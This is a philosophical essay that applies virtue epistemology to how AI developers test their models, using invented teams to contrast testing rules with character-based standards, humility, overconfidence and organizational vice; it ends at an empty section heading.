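# Epistemic Virtues and Vices in How AI Developers Investigate Their Models

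## Epistemic virtues, epistemic vices and testing rules: the basic ideas

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge: what it is, how people come to have it, and when a belief is reasonable to hold. Virtue epistemology is an approach within that field. Its practitioners look at the people who do the knowing, and ask which of their lasting qualities help them find things out and which get in the way. The helpful qualities, such as open-mindedness or care over evidence, are epistemic virtues. The obstructive ones, such as arrogance, are epistemic vices. (Many writers say "intellectual" instead of "epistemic" and mean the same thing.)

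Companies that build AI models do not know in advance what their models will do, so they have a lot to find out. An outsider judging how well a company has investigated its models can ask which tests it ran and what it published. The outsider can also ask what sort of investigator the company is, as virtue epistemologists ask of people.

### Why developers have to study their own models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These are set through training rather than by hand. The developer first trains the model to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right words more likely. The developer then trains the model to behave as intended,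 using sample answers and rewarding the outputs that human raters or automatic graders prefer.

No one writes down how a model will respond to a confused patient or a would-be burglar. Its developer has the code and every parameter but can tell very little from them about how it will behave, whereas an engineer can calculate much of what a bridge will bear from its drawings. Knowing the training target is not enough to predict the model's behaviour either, because many different patterns of behaviour would get the same score on the training examples but differ on a request unlike any of them.

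Developers study a model through evaluations, which are planned tests of what it can do or tends to do. To learn whether a model *can* find security holes, a team might give it software with known holes and count how many it finds. To learn whether it *tends* to flatter people, the team might write several hundred conversations in which the user is wrong and count how often the model agrees. For each test, somebody has to pick the question, write the tasks, choose how hard to push the model, score the outputs and decide what score is good enough. If the results satisfy the company, it releases the model, often with a published account of the tests, and watches for reports of problems, because users will soon put the model into situations that no tester thought of.

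An evaluation is therefore one step in what philosophers call inquiry, the longer process of choosing questions, gathering evidence, interpreting it and deciding when to stop. An inquiry can produce an accurate score and still be poor if the team asked the wrong question or stopped too soon.

### From beliefs to inquirers

For a long time epistemologists mostly examined beliefs, asking whether they were true and whether evidence or a reliable method supported them. On that approach, a good thinker is someone who regularly forms beliefs that meet these standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, virtue epistemologists instead explain what is good or bad about a belief or an inquiry by the qualities of the person behind it. On this view, a belief may be faulty because the person was hasty, and an inquiry because the person was careless.

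Ernest Sosa began modern virtue epistemology with his 1980 paper "The Raft and the Pyramid", which addressed a fairly technical dispute. Epistemologists disagreed about whether justified beliefs rest on foundations or support one another, and Sosa thought the concept of intellectual virtue could settle the question. Lorraine Code, James Montmarquet and Linda Zagzebski focused more on character. In *Recent Work on Virtue Epistemology* (1997), Axtell calls Code's *Epistemic Responsibility* (1987) the first explicit theory of this kind. Code made responsibility the chief intellectual virtue, from which others such as honesty and openness arise, and she wanted epistemologists to pay far more attention to inquiry as an active and social process. Montmarquet (1993) made conscientiousness central, meaning roughly a real desire to reach the truth, and added impartiality, sobriety and courage to keep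 that desire from becoming fanaticism. In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), Zagzebski treats intellectual virtues as acquired excellences much like moral ones. People develop them through practice and by imitating others, and a person who has one both wants contact with reality and usually achieves it.

Axtell explains that accounts like Zagzebski's start with the activity of inquiry and derive their verdict on any single belief from it. An example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from her book helps show the appeal of this approach. Mary looks into her living room, sees a man in her husband's chair and thinks "my husband is sitting in the living room". The man is her husband's brother, but her husband is dozing in another chair where she cannot see him, so her belief is true by luck. Most philosophers deny that she knows it, and many virtue epistemologists explain why by saying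 that to know something is to believe the truth *because of* one's intellectual virtue. Some critics complain that nobody has explained "because of" well enough, but the distinction between being right and being a good inquirer does not depend on that explanation.

### Reliabilists and responsibilists

Virtue epistemologists disagree about what counts as a virtue. Reliabilists count any stable quality that reliably leads to truth, including good eyesight and a good memory. Sosa, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, called a virtue "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error". Because no quality does this everywhere, he tied each virtue to an environment, a field of questions and a set of conditions. For example, a person can judge distances very well in daylight but poorly in fog.

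Responsibilists count a trait as an epistemic virtue or vice only if a person can be held responsible for it. Meehan (2024), in *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, describes these as character traits whose acquisition or operation we partly control, such as open-mindedness and intellectual humility. Good eyesight does not qualify, because people do not acquire it through their own efforts.

Theories of epistemic vice divide in the same way. For a reliabilist, failing memory can be an epistemic vice because it steadily produces false beliefs. Baird and Calvard (2018), in *Epistemic Vices in Organizations*, argued that this conception is not useful for business ethics, because people have no control over the faculties they are born with. They preferred the responsibilist view, on which a vice also requires a blameworthy psychology, and gave as examples a company director's dogmatism and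 a male manager's prejudice against what his female staff know. They cautioned, however, that someone whose employer has trained them to rank gut instinct above evidence has had bad luck and may bear rather little responsibility for the habit.

We need not choose between the reliabilist and responsibilist accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that arguing over the "real" virtues is pointless when there are many ways to excel intellectually, and that a complete theory needs both faculties and character. The study of AI models seems to support this. A reliabilist would ask how often a team's conclusions about its models turn out true, and would add, with Sosa, "about which questions, under which conditions?", since a team may measure coding skill very well but flattery very badly. A responsibilist would ask whether the team's mistakes trace back to habits that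 its members could have changed. An investor choosing between two laboratories might care only about the reliabilist's answer, but anyone who wants to hold a laboratory to account also needs the responsibilist's.

### Cassam's account of vice

In *The Anatomy of Vice*, Quassim Cassam draws on both sides to define an epistemic vice as a "blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible" character trait, attitude or habit of thought that systematically stops people from gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. He calls this view obstructivism.

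Cassam's main example is the American planning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as the journalist Thomas Ricks described it. Senior military figures, including the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, thought that pacifying the country would take at least 300,000 troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, and his deputy Paul Wolfowitz insisted on fewer than 40,000 and derided the higher estimate. In Ricks's account, the knowledge was available and people tried to share it, but Rumsfeld's arrogance stopped him from taking it in. Cassam does not vouch for this history. He uses it to illustrate how a vice can explain someone's failure to know something.

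The definition excludes insomnia, which obstructs knowledge by making people inattentive, because nobody reasonably criticises a person for it and it is not a defect of the intellect. The word "systematically" means that a vice need not obstruct knowledge every time. A closed-minded person may occasionally avoid an error by refusing to listen, but closed-mindedness is still a vice because it generally obstructs knowledge. The definition also does not mention motives. Closed-minded people often want knowledge as much as anyone, and according to the psychological research Cassam cites, they are driven by a wish for a firm answer, which is not a bad thing to want.

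Cassam also separates blame from criticism. People seldom choose to become dogmatic, so they may not be responsible for acquiring the vice, but they may still be responsible for keeping it if they could change. Some people cannot change, and Heather Battaly, another philosopher of vice, gives the example of a young man in the Swat valley whom the Taliban indoctrinated. Cassam answers that the young man's dogmatism may not be his fault but is still open to criticism.

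*Against Obstructivism* raises two objections to Cassam's view: some vices can stay inactive without obstructing anything, and some half-formed good traits obstruct knowledge although their owners deserve no criticism. These half-formed traits do not fall under Cassam's definition, which already requires that the quality deserve criticism, but they do cause difficulty for his further claim that obstructing knowledge is what *makes* a vice a vice. The article proposes a theory based on motives instead. Meehan objects that Cassam requires a vice to obstruct knowledge more often than not, yet accepts that some vices rarely show themselves. She suggests looking at how often harm follows, not at how often the vice appears. That amendment seems right for AI companies, where a bad way of handling surprises can show itself only when there is a surprise.

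A more general objection is that explaining events by people's vices focuses too much on individuals. Deadlines, chains of command and ordinary mental shortcuts also shape what people do, and situationists hold that such factors explain conduct better than lasting traits do. Cassam accepts that a good explanation will nearly always include several factors, and claims only that vice is sometimes one of them.

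For judging AI developers, Cassam's approach has a practical advantage over theories based on motive. Outsiders can rarely tell what a release manager wanted, but they have a better chance of finding out whether the manager's way of working kept the company from learning things. Simplified for this purpose, an epistemic vice is a lasting quality of a person or group that gets in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge, and an epistemic virtue is a lasting quality that helps.

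### Three teams and one flaw

False beliefs, bad inquiries and inquirers with epistemic vices are easy to confuse, so an invented case helps distinguish them.

Suppose three teams, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each build a model that answers questions about medicines. All three models normally correct a user who proposes a dangerous dose, but each confirms the dose in about one in 10,000 long conversations. Each team runs the same evaluation on 5,000 randomly chosen long conversations, then releases its model, mistakenly believing that it always corrects dangerous doses.

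Ash saw no failures. A sample of 5,000 will miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases about 61 per cent of the time (0.9999 to the power of 5,000 is roughly 0.61). Ash published the sample size and explained that 5,000 cases without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about six in ten thousand. It also paid outside pharmacists to hunt for failures by hand, and they found none. Its false belief came mostly from bad luck, though one could argue that it should have used a bigger sample.

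Birch saw one failure, a transcript in which the model confirmed a lethal dose. This was an anomaly, an observation about a model that its developer did not expect and cannot yet explain. The engineer on duty, fourteen hours into her shift, decided that the grading script had misread the transcript and closed the query without reading the script or the transcript. Birch's engineers almost always investigate anomalies, as their records from earlier releases show. Birch conducted a bad inquiry, but one lapse does not make its engineers bad inquirers.

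Cedar saw the same kind of transcript and closed the query with the same explanation, "grader error". Its records from the previous five releases contain more than forty queries closed this way, and nobody ever opened the script. New staff learn within weeks that opening it annoys whoever set the release date. Cedar's staff want to ship on time and have no wish to be ignorant, but on Cassam's account the habit is still a vice.

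Suppose that Cedar's next model has no such flaw. Cedar believes that the model is safe, and the belief is true. Cedar is in something like Mary's position, except that, unlike Mary, Cedar didn't look.

Judging by this one release alone, an outsider could not tell Birch from Cedar. Both ran the same test, found the same anomaly and gave the same wrong explanation. They differ in their earlier records and in what their staff could tell an interviewer.

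### Testing rules and character-based standards

A testing rule requires a developer to complete specific tests, documents or procedures. It may come from a law, a contract or the company's own policy. One example is "Test at least 5,000 long conversations and publish the failure rate." Ash complies with it, and Birch and Cedar can too if they leave out the transcripts they honestly took for grader errors. An inspector can check compliance against a file in an afternoon.

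A character-based standard is a requirement or judgment about how a developer habitually investigates, rather than about single acts. One example is "The developer finds out why an unexpected result occurred before it dismisses the result." Ash meets this standard, Birch meets it with one lapse, and Cedar fails it. A developer can't meet it by running any single test, and an inspector who applies it will need records from several releases, some conversations with staff, and judgment about how many lapses make a habit.

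A better testing rule might be enough in Cedar's case, perhaps one that requires the developer to record the cause of every unexplained failure. But Cedar might simply record "grader error" as the cause. Whether character-based standards catch failures of inquiry that testing rules miss is therefore an open question with practical consequences. It is also an open question whether anyone can assess a developer's character reliably enough to act on the result.

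## Humility, conscientiousness, overconfidence and insouciance in the study of a model

Several traits could explain why Cedar's staff wrote "grader error" and moved on. They may have been unable to admit that their own script had faults, careless, far too sure of the script, or indifferent to whether the explanation was true. Anyone who wants Cedar to improve has to know which, because a remedy for one may not help with another. Philosophers have written at length about intellectual humility, intellectual conscientiousness and epistemic insouciance, and psychologists about overconfidence. They mostly had individuals in mind, so their definitions fit a small team more easily than a whole company.

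### Humility

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person humble. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood say it is caring unusually little about one's own standing, while Dennis Whitcomb and his three co-authors say it is paying proper attention to one's own limitations.

Roberts's *What Is It to Be Intellectually Humble?* (2012), written for general readers of Big Questions Online, argues that humility is unconcern about rank that comes from caring more about something else, which in intellectual matters is knowledge. Roberts rejects the dictionary's "lowly opinion of oneself", since thinking poorly of oneself is no virtue. He also rejects accurate self-assessment as a definition. A man who keeps lamenting that he is an abominable insurance salesman and a woman who proclaims herself a glorious newspaper editor may both be right, but neither is humble, because both are preoccupied with how they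 rank. His example of humility is the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. A student remembered that Moore criticised claims from his own earlier lectures as though an anonymous philosopher had made them, and that he would skip to a later stage of an argument after announcing that he did not know how to get there. Roberts thinks this attitude helps people learn, because someone who has to prove herself right whenever she is wrong in public loses the benefit of the correction.

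Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, offer two counterexamples to the view they call Low Concern, that humility is having little concern for one's own status. Professor P is a brilliant philosopher who loves knowledge so much that he never thinks about status, yet he is not humble, because when someone points out a mistake he justifies it, covers it up or explains it away. The second is a woman who knows her limitations and responds to them well, but who works in a male-dominated profession that marginalises people without status. She and her family would suffer if she stopped caring about her status, and it seems unfair to call her less humble for caring about it.

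Professor P is a slightly strange figure, because it is unclear why someone who cares only about knowledge would cover up his errors. Roberts could reply that the cover-up shows that he cares about status after all, but the woman is a harder case for Roberts.

Whitcomb and colleagues define humility as "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". Limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes, a bad memory, missing skills and habits such as drawing hasty conclusions. Someone is properly attentive if a limitation comes to mind when the occasion calls for it. She owns the limitation if she believes that she has it and that its bad results come from it, admits it, cares about it, and feels regret about it without hostility. A person can fail at any of these. One of their characters is an associate dean who knows that he is terrible at budgets, overspends drastically,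 and blames his staff or the recession. Another is a student who cheerfully concedes that he can't do mathematics or construct an essay, and is quite unmoved. (Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018), in *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, have made a questionnaire out of this definition.)

Five English-speaking software engineers might be choosing the tests for a general-purpose chatbot. They can write excellent coding tests, but none of them can tell whether the model's advice on pesticide doses is right, and none reads Swahili, though some people will ask the chatbot about pesticides in Swahili. If the engineers are humble in Whitcomb's sense, they will notice that their list of tests closely matches their own skills. They will look for an agronomist who reads Swahili, or say in their report that they did not test pesticide advice in Swahili.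 If they resemble the unmoved student, they will write "our evaluations have limitations" in every report and choose the same tests next time.

Roberts's kind of humility helps a little later, when the agronomist, who knows nothing about AI, arrives and tells the engineers that their draft questions are silly. A team leader who doesn't mind looking foolish will find that easier to hear. In the online discussion of Roberts's essay, Alexander Pruss objected that unconcern about status is only part of humility. He argued that a humble person also entrusts some of her beliefs to other people, and needs accurate self-assessment to know which ones. The engineers likewise have to know what they can't judge before they can leave it to someone else.

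The limitations-owning account seems more useful for judging developers. An outsider can compare a team's list of tests with the previous release's list to see whether an admitted gap has closed, but can hardly tell how much the team leader worries about prestige. A laboratory also probably shouldn't want its staff to stop caring about reputation. Tanesini (2018) argues that communities that esteem people for their intellectual qualities are better at seeking knowledge than otherwise identical communities that don't, and that wanting such esteem can be virtuous. If she is right, a laboratory could make use of its engineers' ambition by publicly crediting whoever finds the most embarrassing flaw.

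Motives also raise a difficulty. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a greedy manager whose corporation values humility. He cultivates all the right dispositions to get good ratings from his staff, and then wealth and promotion. They say that he really is humble, but that his humility is not an intellectual virtue because he doesn't have it for the sake of knowledge. If a virtue is just a lasting quality that helps people find things out, his humility might qualify, but it would probably last only as long as the ratings matter.

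This account also says nothing about a person's strengths, so someone could own all her limitations and still boast constantly. Whitcomb and colleagues accept this in part. They argue that a fully consistent person could not do it, because if she properly acknowledges that 5 per cent of people have better memories than hers, she must also see, in the same measured way, that hers is better than the other 95 per cent's. But real people are inconsistent, so they can be humble and arrogant at once. A developer could likewise include a scrupulous page of caveats at the back of a technical report and still call the model "the safest model ever released" in the announcement. Other critics complain that the account leaves out how humble people treat others. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, answers that some of this treatment belongs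 to other virtues, and that owning one's limitations, properly described, already involves other people a good deal.

A person can be too humble. Whitcomb and colleagues place humility between arrogance and servility, and a servile person dwells on her limitations or fails to recognise her strengths. Their example is a student who says little in class because she wrongly thinks she has nothing to offer, and credits her group's success to everyone else. Tanesini's *Intellectual Servility and Timidity* (2018) treats servility as a vice opposed to proper pride in one's achievements. It adds a second vice, timidity, which shows itself as too little concern for other people's esteem.

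Suppose a junior tester finds that a model broke into a common kind of server in 14 of 20 attempts. She writes that she isn't a security specialist, that the servers may be unrepresentative, and that experts would know better, and she leaves the result out of her summary. Each caveat is true, but her managers don't learn that the model can break into servers.

### Conscientiousness

James Montmarquet, whose work on the subject goes back to *Epistemic virtue* (1987), is the main philosopher of conscientiousness. In his account, a conscientious inquirer is as careful with evidence as a person who wanted the truth would be, and is also impartial, sober and courageous.

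Impartiality, sobriety and courage all help in interpreting a result. Suppose that a company's last model revealed users' private details in 6 per cent of test conversations, and the new one does so in 2 per cent. The engineer reading the result also wrote the fix, and she is delighted. To be impartial, she would have to examine the good news as hard as she would have examined bad news, for instance by checking that the grader counts a partial address as a private detail. Sobriety would keep her from announcing a breakthrough after one run. If the new model turns out to reveal partial addresses all the time, and the grader missed them, she'll need courage to say so a week before the release.

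Baird and Calvard draw on the business ethicist Boudewijn de Bruin to distinguish epistemic courage from ordinary courage. A reporter who enters a war zone to do research has the same courage as a soldier but uses it to find things out. A manager shows epistemic courage if she has long believed that her company's product is good for people's health and changes her mind when the evidence turns against it, even though the new belief may harm the company.

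Conscientiousness also affects when people stop testing. Suppose a company will release a model only if it passes a test, and the model is so close to the pass mark that each run is as likely to pass as to fail. If the team runs the test once, the model has a 50 per cent chance of release. If the team allows itself up to five runs and stops at the first pass, the chance is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.5⁵). Nobody has falsified anything, and the team may have a plausible reason for each new run, such as a server fault or a badly worded question. But people who wanted to know whether the model was good enough would have decided on the number of runs beforehand and counted all of them.

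The usual objection is that a careful inquirer can still be wrong. Ptolemy observed the planets carefully and still put the Earth at the center. One such error might be bad luck, like Ash's, but a careful inquirer can also be wrong consistently. Suppose a team has two people independently read every test transcript, settles every disagreement, and keeps immaculate records. But all its test conversations last ten minutes, and its models start to misbehave after an hour. The team will be wrong about every model it releases until someone thinks to test longer conversations.

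Reliabilists will not be impressed by this team's care, and Zagzebski, who thinks virtue requires success, would also hesitate to call it a virtue. Montmarquet's supporters can answer that it would be odd to stop admiring a careful person because circumstances led them to the wrong conclusion. *Is Conscientiousness Always—or Ever—a Virtue?* (Govier, 2010) describes a similar discomfort in ethics. When someone sincerely follows his conscience and does something wrong, we don't quite know whether to praise his conscientiousness while condemning what he did.

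I don't think an assessor has to settle this, because knowing whether the team was careful helps decide whether to criticise it, while users need to know whether it was right. A developer that offers its diligence as evidence that its model is safe has answered the wrong question. Being careful should also make a team more likely to be right over time. When users report trouble after an hour of conversation, a conscientious team will lengthen its tests, and a team that keeps its ten-minute limit despite such reports is no longer being careful, however good its records are.

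### Overconfidence

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) distinguished three senses in which researchers had used the word "overconfidence". *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, or that you have more ability, control or chance of success than you have. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated herself. *Overplacement* is ranking yourself too high, as when a student believes her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. Psychologists usually test for it by asking for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the person is 90 per cent sure contains it. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

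A developer can be overconfident in three ways. It may believe that its testers found nine in ten of a model's serious faults when they found six in ten (overestimation), or that it tests more thoroughly than its rivals when most of them do as well or better (overplacement). It may also be too sure of what a model will score (overprecision).

These mistakes need not occur together, and Moore and Healy argue that people often err in opposite directions on two of them. People have imperfect information about how they did and worse information about how others did, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. A person's estimate is *w* × (what she expected) + (1 − *w*) × (her impression of how it went), where *w* is between 0 and 1 and is larger for other people's scores than for her own. Suppose everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but the quiz is very hard and everyone gets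 2. If *w* is one third for a person's own score and two thirds for other people's, she will guess that she got 3 and the others got 4. She overestimates her own score but wrongly thinks she did worse than everyone else. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets 8, she will guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, so she underestimates her own score but wrongly thinks she beat them.

The same may not hold for laboratories, since the evidence comes from quizzes. If it does, a developer's modesty about its rank is weak evidence that it judges its own work soundly. Testing a model for an unfamiliar danger is hard, and a team doing it could sincerely say "others are ahead of us on this" while believing it had found far more than it had.

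In one example of overprecision, a team predicts a range for each of 20 evaluation scores before the results come in, choosing each range so that it is 90 per cent sure the score will fall inside. The team should expect about 18 scores to fall within their ranges, but only 11 (55 per cent) do. Luck is a poor explanation, because if every range really had a 90 per cent chance of containing its score, and the scores were independent, 11 or fewer would fall inside only about six times in 100,000.

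The scores probably aren't independent, though. If the model is much more capable than anybody expected, several scores will exceed their ranges together, and the nine misses may come largely from one mistake. So the team should check where the misses fell. If all nine scores landed above their ranges, the team underestimated the model and should have set its ranges higher. If some landed above and some below, the ranges were too narrow.

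The team can estimate how much too narrow its ranges are. If its errors roughly follow a bell curve, a 90 per cent range should extend 1.64 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) either side of its middle. A range that catches only 55 per cent of scores extends about 0.76. The team's errors are therefore about 2.2 times as spread out as it assumed, and a forecast of 60 to 70 should have been about 54 to 76. This correction is rough because it is based on only twenty forecasts. The team's long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 32 and 77 per cent, so its ranges might need to be anywhere from 1.4 to 4 times as wide.

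The width of a forecast range could easily affect a decision to stop testing. Suppose the company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 75 on a test of hacking skill. A team that forecasts a score of 60 to 70 will see no reason to prepare the safeguards or test much further, while a team that forecasts 54 to 76 has to consider doing both.

A reliabilist could call this overprecision a vice as soon as it consistently produces false beliefs. On Cassam's definition, a vice must also deserve criticism, and a first set of bad forecasts hardly does. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, find that people are aware of how much they don't know but do not know how to account for that ignorance in the ranges they give. Such people are misjudging, and they would probably welcome help.

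A vice is also a lasting quality, and some forms of overconfidence may not last. Li (2024) found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks, while overprecision might be, depending on how researchers elicit it. An assessor therefore has a better case for calling a team's overconfidence a trait when the team gives ranges that are too narrow than when it overrates its performance or its rank.

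I suggest that the bias becomes a vice when the team has what it needs to correct it and doesn't. A team that records its 55 per cent and widens its next ranges has made a mistake and learned from it. If it gets 55 per cent on the next four models as well, and each time explains each of the nine misses as a special case, its overconfidence has become a habit that keeps it ignorant and that it could have avoided.

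### Insouciance

Some teams never score their forecasts, which may be because they are sure of them or because they don't care. Cassam (2018), in *Epistemic Insouciance*, uses that term for the second attitude, a casual indifference to whether one's beliefs fit the facts or have decent evidence behind them. Insouciant people treat the search for evidence as a nuisance, partly because they see complex questions as simpler than they are.

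Cassam's examples are British politicians in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. When an interviewer pressed Michael Gove to admit that most experts disagreed with him about the economic benefits of leaving, Gove replied that people "have had enough of experts". A defender of Gove could say that he distrusted those particular experts and cared about the truth as much as anyone. Accusations of insouciance face this difficulty in general, because distrust of the evidence and indifference to it can look alike from the outside.

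Cassam draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to distinguish insouciance from lying. Frankfurt pointed out that a liar must think he knows the truth, since he is trying to hide it, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to whether what he says is true. For Cassam, insouciance is the attitude that leads people to produce bullshit. It can also lead them to ignore a certain kind of evidence, which obstructs knowledge even if they make no statement.

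Insouciance also differs from opposing knowledge, which Cassam, following Jason Baehr, calls epistemic malevolence. His example is the tobacco industry, which paid scientists to make the public doubt that smoking causes cancer. The industry cared a great deal about the evidence, and many executives gave up smoking when they saw it. Malevolence of this kind is a policy that people can choose or drop, whereas they seldom choose to be insouciant, because they seldom choose what they care about.

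Four release managers could each publish the sentence "Extensive testing found no serious problems" for different reasons. One has read the results and misunderstood them. Another has read the transcript in which the model confirmed a lethal dose, and is lying. A third has also read it, and is paying a consultant to cast doubt on the outside pharmacists who found the same fault. The fourth has not asked what the testing found, because the sentence was in last year's report and nobody objected to it. Only the fourth is insouciant, and his sentence is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense even if it happens to be true.

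The fourth manager needn't despise safety or the people who work on it to be insouciant, because indifference is enough. Cassam first links insouciance with contempt for facts, evidence or the public, but he accepts Heather Battaly's point that a mere slacker doesn't have the energy for contempt. He also allows that someone may take an insouciant attitude to one question even though it is out of character, so a single careless report doesn't prove that its writer has the vice.

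Baird and Calvard use "insouciance" a little differently from Cassam. Their insouciant manager dismisses the value of true beliefs and prefers comforting ones. He is not wholly indifferent to evidence, since he has to notice which evidence would be uncomfortable in order to avoid it, and he may react strongly when a colleague shows it to him. A team that avoids a test because it fears the result is probably closer to this manager than to Cassam's slacker.

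In AI companies, it is probably more common for a team to care very much about the wrong thing. Suppose a team measures safety by how often its model refuses a fixed list of 1,000 dangerous requests. Its engineers check the scoring three times, argue about single answers, and work all weekend to raise the refusal rate from 97 to 99 per cent. They then report that the model is safe, though nobody has asked whether it also refuses reworded versions of these requests.

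The engineers are careful about the refusal rate, but people can be painstaking about a number and indifferent to what it is supposed to measure. Whether the engineers are insouciant about safety depends on why nobody asked if the model would also refuse reworded requests. If they considered rewording and wrongly concluded that it would make little difference, they cared about safety but misjudged. If they care about the rate only because it gets the model released, they resemble Frankfurt's bullshitter, who is interested in facts only so far as they help him get away with what he says. One way to find out is to show them twenty reworded requests that the model answered. Engineers who care about safety will be alarmed and will probably want to change the list, while the others will point out that the metric doesn't cover rewording.

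### Not caring and misjudging

Overprecise forecasters usually care about being right, as do conscientious people with an unlucky method and junior testers who bury their findings in caveats. Insouciant people do not care, or do not care about the question that matters. Failures of humility can come from misjudgment or from indifference. The five engineers may never have noticed that their tests match their skills, in which case they have misjudged their own competence. The student who concedes all his weaknesses and shrugs has judged himself accurately but is indifferent to them.

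People who care but misjudge mostly need information and technique. An overprecise team would benefit from a record of how often its past estimates were right and a rule for widening its ranges. The team with the ten-minute conversations needs someone to suggest talking for an hour, and the engineers need an agronomist. These remedies are fairly easy to provide, and they work because the people who receive them want to be right.

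Calibration checks do much less for insouciant researchers than for overconfident ones. Suppose a regulator, worried about overconfidence, requires every developer to submit 90 per cent ranges for 20 scores and to show that about 90 per cent of the ranges contained the actual score. An insouciant team can write "0 to 100" for eighteen of them and "exactly 3" for the other two. It will almost certainly achieve a hit rate of 90 per cent without forecasting anything.

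Changing indifferent people's circumstances may be more promising. Steven Bland, in *Social Virtue Epistemology* (Alfano, Klein and de Ridder 2022), suggests a similar general rule, that the vices reliabilists study respond best to changes inside the person and the vices responsibilists study respond best to changes outside. Neil Levy, in the same volume, thinks that for many purposes it is best to intervene on the environment. At Cedar this might mean that an engineer whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date decides when a query is closed, or that the release manager has to answer to the board in person for each unexplained failure. Cassam agrees that people can change an attitude indirectly by changing their surroundings, but he warns that power and privilege may sustain insouciance, and people rarely give those up in order to think better. Changed incentives may also produce nothing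 deeper than the greedy manager's humility, though a company whose staff investigate anomalies for a bonus still learns more than one whose staff don't investigate them.

Cassam thinks that information can sometimes help insouciant people too, by showing them that their attitude rests on a false belief. If Cedar's staff dismiss failed tests because they believe that the grader is nearly always at fault, it would be worth reopening their forty queries and showing them how many of the failures were real. Overconfidence can produce the same neglect as indifference, since people who are certain of the answer see no point in checking, so an assessor can learn rather little from the fact that a team didn't look. It would be more telling to see whether the team, after one of its "grader errors" turns out to be a lethal dose, goes back to the other thirty-nine or corrects only that one.

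## Whether an organization can have an epistemic character

Suppose fifteen engineers closed Cedar's forty queries. Most had been careful in earlier jobs, and several have since moved to Birch, where they investigate anomalies as thoroughly as their colleagues. It seems unfair to call them careless, yet Cedar's work was careless. If the carelessness belongs to Cedar and not to its engineers, then a company can have a trait of its own, and philosophers disagree about what that would involve.

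### Groups and their members

On the summative view, a group has a trait if all or most of its members have it. Sometimes this is plainly what people mean. In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker (2009) gives the example of calling people who choose Swedish cars safety conscious, which describes the buyers individually, since they do nothing together. But Meyer (2023) reports in *The epistemic vices of corporations* that most philosophers reject the summative view as a general account because groups can show traits that their members lack.

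The standard example is Reza Lahroodi's church committee. Each member is open-minded about gay rights and privately takes unfamiliar arguments on the subject seriously, but when they meet as a committee, they dismiss the same arguments without discussion. In a passage quoted in de Ridder's *Three models for collective intellectual virtues* (2022), Lahroodi suggests that the members have absorbed certain standards for doing the committee's work and want others to see them following the church's line. Real boards can also be incurious when their members are not. In *Incorporating virtue*, a chapter about banks, the business ethicist Boudewijn de Bruin describes a study of outside directors at American finance firms. Many of them badly wanted to investigate matters they thought important, but they had few chances to deal with the company and could not speak to certain people.

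A defender of the summative view could reply that the committee members do become narrow-minded, but only while serving on the committee, and that the group's trait is still the sum of theirs. Fricker accepts that this reply has some force, so she offers another example. The committee of an amateur dramatics society may care deeply about the society's future, although each member, as a local resident, is sick of its actors taking all the parking places. The members care *as committee members*, and nobody can describe that attitude without mentioning the group. The dispute matters less to someone assessing a laboratory, because both sides agree that people may think differently in a group than they do alone. Assessing the members of Lahroodi's committee individually, away from their committee work, would therefore reveal very little about the committee.

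### Committing together

Fricker's positive account borrows from Margaret Gilbert, who holds that people can form a "plural subject" by openly showing one another that they are willing to do something as a body. Two people who agree to go for a walk have done this, and if one jumps on a passing bus, she owes the other an explanation. For Fricker, a group has a virtue if its members jointly commit to a good end because it is good, and the group then reliably achieves it. Her example is a research team that commits to running its experiments once more to be sure. If one researcher moves on to something else instead, the others are entitled to ask why.

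Some virtues are more like skills and need no special motive. Four soldiers on night watch are vigilant as a group if they agree to each watch a different direction and reliably spot whoever is coming. Vices may also involve a shared motive or none. A team can be jointly set on presenting its findings as proven whatever the evidence, and a night watch can be negligent because its members play cards and nod off.

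The members need not all be equally keen. Fricker calls those who merely go along with the commitment passengers, and those who take no part in it stowaways. Passengers deserve some credit for a group's virtue, though less than the people who lead. Stowaways deserve no credit for a group's virtue and no blame for its vice. At Cedar, the manager who set the release date might be leading, most of the engineers would be passengers, and a tester who quietly opens the grading script after hours would be a stowaway. These distinctions help critics fault a company without blaming everyone who works there.

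Fricker's account suits committees and small teams better than large companies. Strictly speaking, she says, a committee with a stowaway, a member who doesn't share the commitment, does not have the virtue, and only the members who share the commitment do. A company with three thousand employees will always have stowaways, so it could hardly ever have a virtue. De Rooij (2022), in *Group Character*, objects that joint commitments are too easy to make and to drop. People normally need years to acquire a virtue, but a group could adopt a good motive in one meeting and, if everyone agreed, abandon it in the next. Fricker can answer the first complaint, since a group also has to live up to its commitment over time. Her answer to the second is weaker, because a record of good conduct doesn't show that the group would keep its commitment.

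Cedar's staff simply don't look, and they may never have committed themselves to anything. Meyer reports a suggestion by Adam Carter and Fernando Broncano-Berrocal that would cover this case, namely that a group can have a vice merely because it lacks a commitment to good epistemic motives. Otherwise, they argue, no group could be intellectually lazy or cowardly.

### Working as a virtuous agent would

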